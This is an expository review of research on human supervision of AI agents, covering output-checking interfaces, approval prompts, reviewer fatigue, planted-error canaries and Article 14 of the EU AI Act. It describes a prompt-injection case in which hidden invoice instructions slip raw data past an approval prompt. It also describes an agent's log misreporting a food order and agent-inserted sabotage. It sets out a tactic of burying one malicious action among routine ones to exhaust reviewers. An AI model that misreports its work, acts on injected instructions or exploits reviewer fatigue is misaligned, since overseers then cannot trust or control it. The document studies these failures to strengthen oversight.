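Programmers can at least run an agent's code to check it, but someone who asks an agent to find information on the web often has only its answer and a record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

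In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once with the standard record. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the order contained only two.

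The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. They saw each design with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to errors that were easier to spot. They took longest with the specification, at almost nine minutes per task.

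Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that it was what they would have done themselves. An agent can follow a reasonable process and still misread a page, so a summary of the process may reassure people without exposing the error. Developers who review only an agent's plan run a similar risk.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard record and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

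| | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants recognized errors faster with the new interface than with the standard record, but they didn't recognize more of them. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the standard record but accepted with the new interface.

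The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard record, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so low confidence was some indication of an error. With the new interface, that difference disappeared, possibly because the interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's own record described as met, even if the record was wrong. But each condition had only 11 missed errors, so the rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

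### Approving an agent's actions

In the experiments so far, people judged finished work. With an approval prompt, they have to judge an action before it happens, often with little information about what led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

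In an experiment published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They used one of four versions of the prompt, with 20 people per version:

- The first gave a short description of the action.
- The second added the action's exact details.
- The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

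The results can be converted into sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) by counting refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and refusal of a legitimate one as a false alarm. With the first version, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests and 10 of 120 legitimate ones, for a hit rate of 0.45 and a false-alarm rate of 0.083. These rates give d′ = −0.13 + 1.38 ≈ 1.26 (using unrounded z-scores) and c = −½(−0.13 − 1.38) ≈ 0.75.

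| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
| Combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

The share of unsafe requests that people approved fell by more than half, partly because they got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and partly because they became more willing to refuse requests of either kind. The greater willingness to refuse seems to have mattered more. On its own, it would have reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55% to about 33%, while raising refusals of legitimate requests from 8% to about 21%. If people had only got better at telling the requests apart, approvals of unsafe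 requests would have fallen to about 45%.

The evidence for the change in criterion is also stronger. If all the decisions were independent, the fall in c from the first version to the fourth would be about four times its standard error, and the rise in d′ would be a little less than twice its standard error. But each person made 12 decisions, so both estimates are less certain than this.

The distinction affects how much of the benefit would last in real work. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, so being more willing to refuse helped. If only 1% were unsafe, people who behaved as they did with the fourth version would refuse about 148 of every 1,000 requests, and only 7 or 8 of those refusals would be correct. They would probably soon become more willing to approve requests, but an improvement in sensitivity should remain.

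Only the comparison between the third and fourth versions tests whether organizing the facts helps, because both contained the same facts. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the fourth version, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version. The statements of combined effect were always correct in this experiment, but the monitoring software meant to produce them failed to flag 13 of 120 violations in a separate test. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice an incorrect statement.

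People outside the software industry also approve many actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions and 94% of the actions that the tasks required, so they distinguished between the two to some extent.

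But going beyond a task is not always an error. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome, and 88% allowed it. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach falls to 32%. People who had first written their own general rules approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. That figure is harder to interpret because their rules determined which requests they saw, and some of them joined after random assignment had ended.

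### What approval rates can and can't show

In everyday use, people approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

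A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are supervising badly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful supervisor refuses 9 of the dangerous requests and 21 safe ones. An inattentive supervisor refuses 30 requests at random, probably including none of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of requests, while a supervisor who made no mistakes would approve 99%. To tell these supervisors apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

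Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. But this rate is only loosely comparable to the rejection rate for permission prompts. Someone may reject a sound plan because they want a different approach, while there is rarely any reason to refuse permission for a routine command.

Anthropic also ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and at some point in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

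This is much stronger evidence of poor checking than the approval rate. It is also the closest any of these experiments comes to a long watch for a rare event, and the fall resembles the vigilance decrement. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and none of the testers' own files were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic didn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate d′ or c. The company was also arguing for replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check.

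Sometimes even a careful person couldn't make a good decision from the approval prompt. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of mishandled files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which the user can't know without opening it.

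### How supervision changes with experience

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. According to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a report Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

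People may be learning to intervene when something looks wrong instead of checking every step. That would be a sensible use of their time if they interrupt at the right moments, but the figures don't show whether they do. Interruptions should also rise simply because users who have turned off approval prompts have no other way to stop an action. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* adds that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

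Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt an agent only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while the agent pauses to consult them about twice as often. Users may therefore depend on the agent to recognize when it needs help.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people in open-source projects over about seven months of 2025. Each review was of a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code, written by an AI agent. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comparing the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record gives a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people declined over the same period, so reviewers weren't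 becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That pattern is weak evidence, because reviewers would also do both if the code had fewer faults. The agents received updates during those months, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Reviews also came later, after a median of 13.5 hours compared with 3.9, but the delay could be due to a longer queue and is little indication of how long anyone spent reading.

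Developers' own accounts suggest that people who carefully review an agent's code don't take the same care with its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of actions without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to be reliable. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people review actions closely either. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after adjustment for how much people used agents, which was needed because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

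### Short sessions and frequent errors

The experiments differ from everyday supervision most obviously in how often something was wrong.

| Experiment | People | Share of cases with an error | Work per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 67%, half of them silent | 6 tasks |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 | 50% | 10 assertions in 45 to 60 minutes |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | 50% | 8 answers in an hour |
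| Hossain and colleagues | 80 | 50% | 12 requests in about 20 minutes |
| Yan | 113 | 39% | 18 actions, with the whole session taking about 11 minutes |
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One dangerous command per session | One coding session |

Researchers use frequent errors so that each participant encounters enough of them in a manageable number of trials. If 1% of requests were unsafe, a participant would have to judge about 1,000 to encounter 10 unsafe ones. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving each of many people a single dangerous command, but researchers can't use that design to measure whether one person gets better or worse at catching such commands over weeks.

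People miss more errors when errors are rare, so detection rates in most of these experiments are probably higher than they would be in work where agents seldom fail. Low stakes, however, lower detection rates. One participant in the coding experiment said they would have checked more if the tasks had been serious. A developer responsible for a payment system also knows the code far better than a volunteer seeing it for the first time. Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so it isn't clear whether professionals at work catch more or fewer errors than the participants did.

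The samples are also too small for the comparisons that designers most need. An experiment would need about 450 unsafe requests per version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, even if every decision were independent. Hossain and colleagues had 120. The large differences, such as the gap between visible and silent errors, can be detected with smaller samples.

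Errors that researchers plant or select may also differ from those a supervisor would otherwise face. A planted error usually has one location and one correct repair, while an agent that misunderstands a request can make many changes that are consistent with each other but wrong. The experiments on code and approvals also relied on somebody knowing the right answer, but in the first web study, participants changed their minds about what they wanted as they saw the results, and some accepted small errors. One participant asked for six recipes, noticed that the agent had returned only five, and decided that five were enough.

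## Measures that keep supervisors effective

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants knew that the automatic checks were basic but still left 43 of 71 silent errors unrepaired. A warning alone is therefore not enough, and employers and designers who want better checking probably have to change the schedule, the training or the tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists more than 20 ways to do this. Researchers have tested few of them on people who supervise AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from baggage screening, simulators and driving.

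### Breaks and rotation

Mackworth's observers detected about 84% of signals in the first half-hour and about 76% on average over two hours. Two people who swapped every half-hour could stay near 84% if each recovered fully between turns. The employer has to pay for a second trained person, though that person can do other work between turns.

Swapping supervisors is also more disruptive when the newcomer has more to learn about the current situation. The plant operators Bainbridge described arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, so swapping them every half-hour would leave them always catching up. Someone who approves unrelated requests from an AI agent has almost nothing to hand over.

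Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which would combine rest with practice. But a supervisor who has become reluctant to raise alarms because errors are rare may be just as reluctant after a break, since breaks don't change how often errors occur.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, a system that inserts images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must attend remedial training.

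Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it also makes threats seem less rare to them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports experiments in which planted targets scattered through a search made people better at finding rare ones.

By a rough calculation, planting errors could save a software company money. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 changes by an agent, 10 of them faulty, and the company adds 100 changes with planted errors. If the developer's miss rate falls from 30% to 16%, as it did for Wolfe's volunteers when targets became ten times as common, the developer misses about 1.6 real errors instead of 3. At $30 a review, the planted changes cost $3,000, or about $2,100 for each additional real error caught. That is worth paying if an error costs $10,000, as in the earlier billing example, but the company also has to write believable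 errors and keep them out of the product.

Planted errors are hard to make believable. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, point out that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make threat image projection less effective. In code, a wrong sign in a formula is much easier to plant than a plausible misreading of the whole request, so reviewers might get most of their practice on errors they would have caught anyway.

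Planted errors can also measure how well someone is checking. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. The dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into its testers' sessions worked the same way. But an individual's score is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. One miss is very weak evidence that the reviewer is tired, so the results are more useful for assessing a whole team.

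### Experience of failure and practice by hand

People may check a machine more carefully if they have seen it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this kind of training in a 2008 experiment with 24 volunteers and a simulated life-support system. Some volunteers practiced with a diagnostic aid that occasionally gave a wrong answer, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was too small to show how many wrong decisions the extra checking would prevent.

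This training requires only a practice session with a few prepared failures. For example, a company could give new users of a coding agent a small project in which the agent's errors are already known. But the effect may fade once people have worked with a reliable system for months. It may also be limited to the kind of failure they practiced, because someone who has seen an aid give a wrong diagnosis learns to doubt its diagnoses but may not learn to look for problems it never mentions.

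Another option is to return the task to the person now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996. According to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, people who had temporarily returned to manual control then monitored the automation better than people whose system had stayed fully automatic.

The timing of these returns matters. In 1995, Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with shorter cycles, but they had to work harder and prioritized one part of the job over the others. Merat and colleagues compared handing a car back to the driver on a fixed schedule with handing it back when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Drivers controlled the car better on the fixed schedule. This favors planned periods of manual work over surprise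 ones, at least when the person has to take over something already moving.

Developers now get very little manual practice. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 14 experienced users of coding agents estimated in interviews that they did only about 6% of their coding without AI. Manual practice also adds proportionally more time as agents get faster. Suppose a task takes one hour with an agent and five hours without. Doing one task in 20 by hand then raises the total time from 20 hours to 24, or by 20%. If each task takes only half an hour with the agent, the same practice raises the total from 10 hours to 14.5, or by 45%.

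### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People tend to be drawn toward an answer they see first, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is to have supervisors record their own judgment before the machine shows its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues list several other forcing steps, which make a person think at the moment of decision. An interface can let the person choose when to see the AI's output, offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, or prompt the person to state the assumption behind an approval.

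In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, steps that forced people to think about AI advice reduced overreliance on it more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction would therefore tend to remove these steps.

A radiologist can read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion, although this gives up some of the time the AI might have saved. A developer would have to write the code to do the same with an agent's work. Before opening that work, the developer could instead note two ways it might be wrong and a test that would reveal each. Most of the failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment occurred when participants chose what to check, which suggests this step would help, although the experiment didn't test it.

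Forcing steps are practical only if they are rare. A 20-second question on each of 100 daily approval prompts takes 33 minutes a day, while the same question on five irreversible actions takes less than two. Supervisors would probably also come to answer frequent questions by habit, like the pilots who answered checklist items without looking.

### Fewer and better-chosen decisions

Most agents rely on people to approve their actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of 21 agent products in April 2026. A single request to reorganize code can produce dozens of prompts. Users can avoid these prompts by choosing "always allow", but these permissions accumulate, and the products had no systematic way to narrow them.

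Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled how sending a person more decisions can make a system less safe. Turan collected 125 actions a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases, and labeled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score. It sends actions above a threshold to a human reviewer, which is called escalating them, and lets the others go ahead. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

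r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no errors in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

The guard is safest at an intermediate escalation rate, because dangerous actions go ahead without review if it escalates too little, while too many escalations use up the reviewer's attention on routine actions before the dangerous ones arrive.

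| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which wasn't measured in real reviewers. The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the guard could hold the actions and present the riskiest first, adding harmless ones at the end would never make the outcome worse in this model. An agent usually has to wait for each approval, so holding actions would slow it down, but the guard could do this where a person reviews a batch of finished changes. The modeled reviewer never recovers from fatigue, so the model can't show how much a break would help.

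The earlier rule for when a check is worth doing treats the chance of finding an error as fixed. The model adds the possibility that each check makes the next one less reliable. If so, checking harmless actions makes supervisors more likely to miss a dangerous one, though this effect stays hidden until one gets through.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions lets the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. A guard that escalates only 26% keeps the reviewer reliable up to about 100 routine actions. After about 250, the second guard does no better than the first. These results assume that the guard escalates the malicious action.

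Choosing which decisions to escalate also requires some agreement about what is risky. Turan had three reviewers label all 125 actions and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.52, which means the reviewers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The most lenient one labeled 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one only 45. But all three were AI models told to play roles with different attitudes to risk (cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance), so some of the disagreement was built in. The figure is weak evidence of how far human reviewers would agree. The disagreement is still a good reason for a company to settle its own policy on borderline actions before it scores anyone's decisions as right or wrong.

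Automatic checks can narrow what people need to examine, but people may ignore the warnings these checks produce. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. When a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code. Blocking the most dangerous actions is therefore safer than only warning people about them.

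### Supervising several agents at once

Developers often start a second agent to fill the time they spend waiting for the first. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, most of whom usually ran three agents at once. They failed to notice when agents had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, a tool to help developers supervise several agents at once. It shows which tasks depend on each other, records each agent's work, and has a dashboard that highlights agents needing attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. With it, they completed an average of 5.7 of 6 tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and finished tasks 63% faster. They also ran about one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control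 or more successful at redirecting the agents.

The experiment didn't require anyone to review the code, so it can't show whether people caught more errors or fewer. More agents do mean more code to read. Long and colleagues cite estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. An agent that writes 150 lines a minute for 10 minutes of every hour produces 1,500 lines, which take 50 minutes to read at 30 lines a minute. One agent can therefore fill nearly all of a careful reviewer's time. A dashboard can show the developer which agent has stopped, but it doesn't give them more time to read what a second and third agent have written. Running several agents also removes the waiting periods that might have served as breaks.

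### Sensing the supervisor's state

Sensors might show when a supervisor is no longer fit to check the automation. Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues (2026), who work for the cockpit electronics maker Collins Aerospace, reviewed the evidence for pilots in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation*. Fatigue tends to slow the heart and breathing, lengthen blinks and keep the eyes closed more of the time. On an EEG, it increases slow theta activity and reduces faster beta activity.

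Physiological sensors are most useful when the body changes before the person notices. In one experiment on oxygen shortage, pilots' blood oxygen dropped and their heart rate rose within two or three minutes, but they reported no symptoms for about eight. An alert based on blood oxygen might have helped the pilots of Helios Flight 522, who misread a warning horn and then passed out.

Fatigue is harder to measure. In a review of 18 studies of drivers, systems that used variation in the time between heartbeats detected fatigue with 44% to 100% accuracy. In a study of 90 pilots in flight, accuracy was about 89%. But a fast heartbeat can come from stress, illness or a difficult landing, and normal readings differ widely between people. Hardly any recordings exist of pilots known to be impaired in flight, so most systems were trained on simulator data.

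Even an accurate fatigue detector gives many false alarms if most supervisors are alert. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of tired supervisors and 90% of alert ones, and 5% of supervisors are tired at any time. In 1,000 checks, it will identify 45 of the 50 tired supervisors and wrongly flag 95 alert ones, so only about a third of its alarms will be right. That may be accurate enough to suggest a break, but not to take control away from a pilot.

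Even a reliable measure of fatigue wouldn't show whether someone had noticed a particular error. The experiments described earlier found no dependable sign of noticing in eye movements, heart rate or EEG.

Employers can also look for warning signs in the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether supervisors disagree with the agent less often, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Tracking these signs requires no body sensors, but supervisors may also disagree less because the agent has improved.

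The main objection to these measures is that they are workplace surveillance, and an employer could use data collected for safety to judge performance or dismiss people. Mitchell and colleagues accept this objection and leave the trade-off unresolved. They also point out that a measure loses its value once people work toward it. For example, a developer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the review window open while doing something else. Uber filmed its test drivers but rarely watched the video, so the drivers lost some privacy for little gain in safety. It might be fairer to show the readings only to the supervisor, who could then decide to stop, but that relies on tired people to decide sensibly.

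Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a person's workload from their surroundings instead of observing them directly. Their example is a sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine. The vessel already records its depth, how often it maneuvers and how many other ships are nearby, so software could use these data to hold back minor alerts at busy times. It would save every held-back alert for a later audit and still send people some routine cases to review. For a developer, similar data might include the number of agents waiting and the hours since the last break. Conklin and colleagues haven't yet tested whether such data predict how well people review alerts.

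### Whether agents degrade their supervisors

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that current agents make people worse at supervising them. Agents produce more text than anyone can read and repeatedly ask for approval, so people stop examining what they approve. Over time, people who hand their work to agents also lose the skills they need to judge it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage checking.

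There is good evidence that attention declines during long sessions, but the colonoscopy studies give mixed results on loss of skill. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened to any agent.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that approving a series of actions is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They also cite users' reports of trouble concentrating and an EEG study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. This is their weakest answer, because writing an essay isn't supervision and users can't report how many errors they miss. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which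 may mean that people do adapt.

Those who doubt that better tools alone will keep supervisors effective agree that tools are part of the solution. They note, however, that explanations can be wrong and can anchor people's judgment. The experiments on web agents support this concern, since a clearer interface made people more confident in wrong answers without helping them recognize more errors. An interface also cannot give reviewers enough time or rest. Still, some of the most promising results with agents come from tools, such as approval screens that show an action's consequences.

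The last objection is that better-aligned AI will make human supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliable alignment, and that training on human preferences can't guarantee it because people prefer fluent, agreeable answers. These are good reasons to keep human supervision for now, but they don't rule out giving particular decisions to software. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, so an automatic check wouldn't have to be very good to do better. Mitchell and colleagues include automatic checks in their list, so they seem to accept automating decisions that don't need judgment.

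Passi and Singh reach similar conclusions in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that supervisors need to understand the system, see what it is doing, control it and be able to intervene in time. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make the agents' work easier to inspect, and the organizations that use them to give supervisors time, training and authority, because otherwise supervisors mainly serve to take the blame.

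### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some of this for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
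- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 requires the measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it sets no minimum detection rate, maximum workload or schedule of breaks. A system could therefore have every required control and still leave its supervisors too tired or too rushed to use them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, a more demanding test than checking for a stop button.

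Training people about automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since it reduced their errors of commission but not of omission.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second person may see the first one's conclusion, although experiments on double-checking suggest this can matter when people are busy.

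None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.
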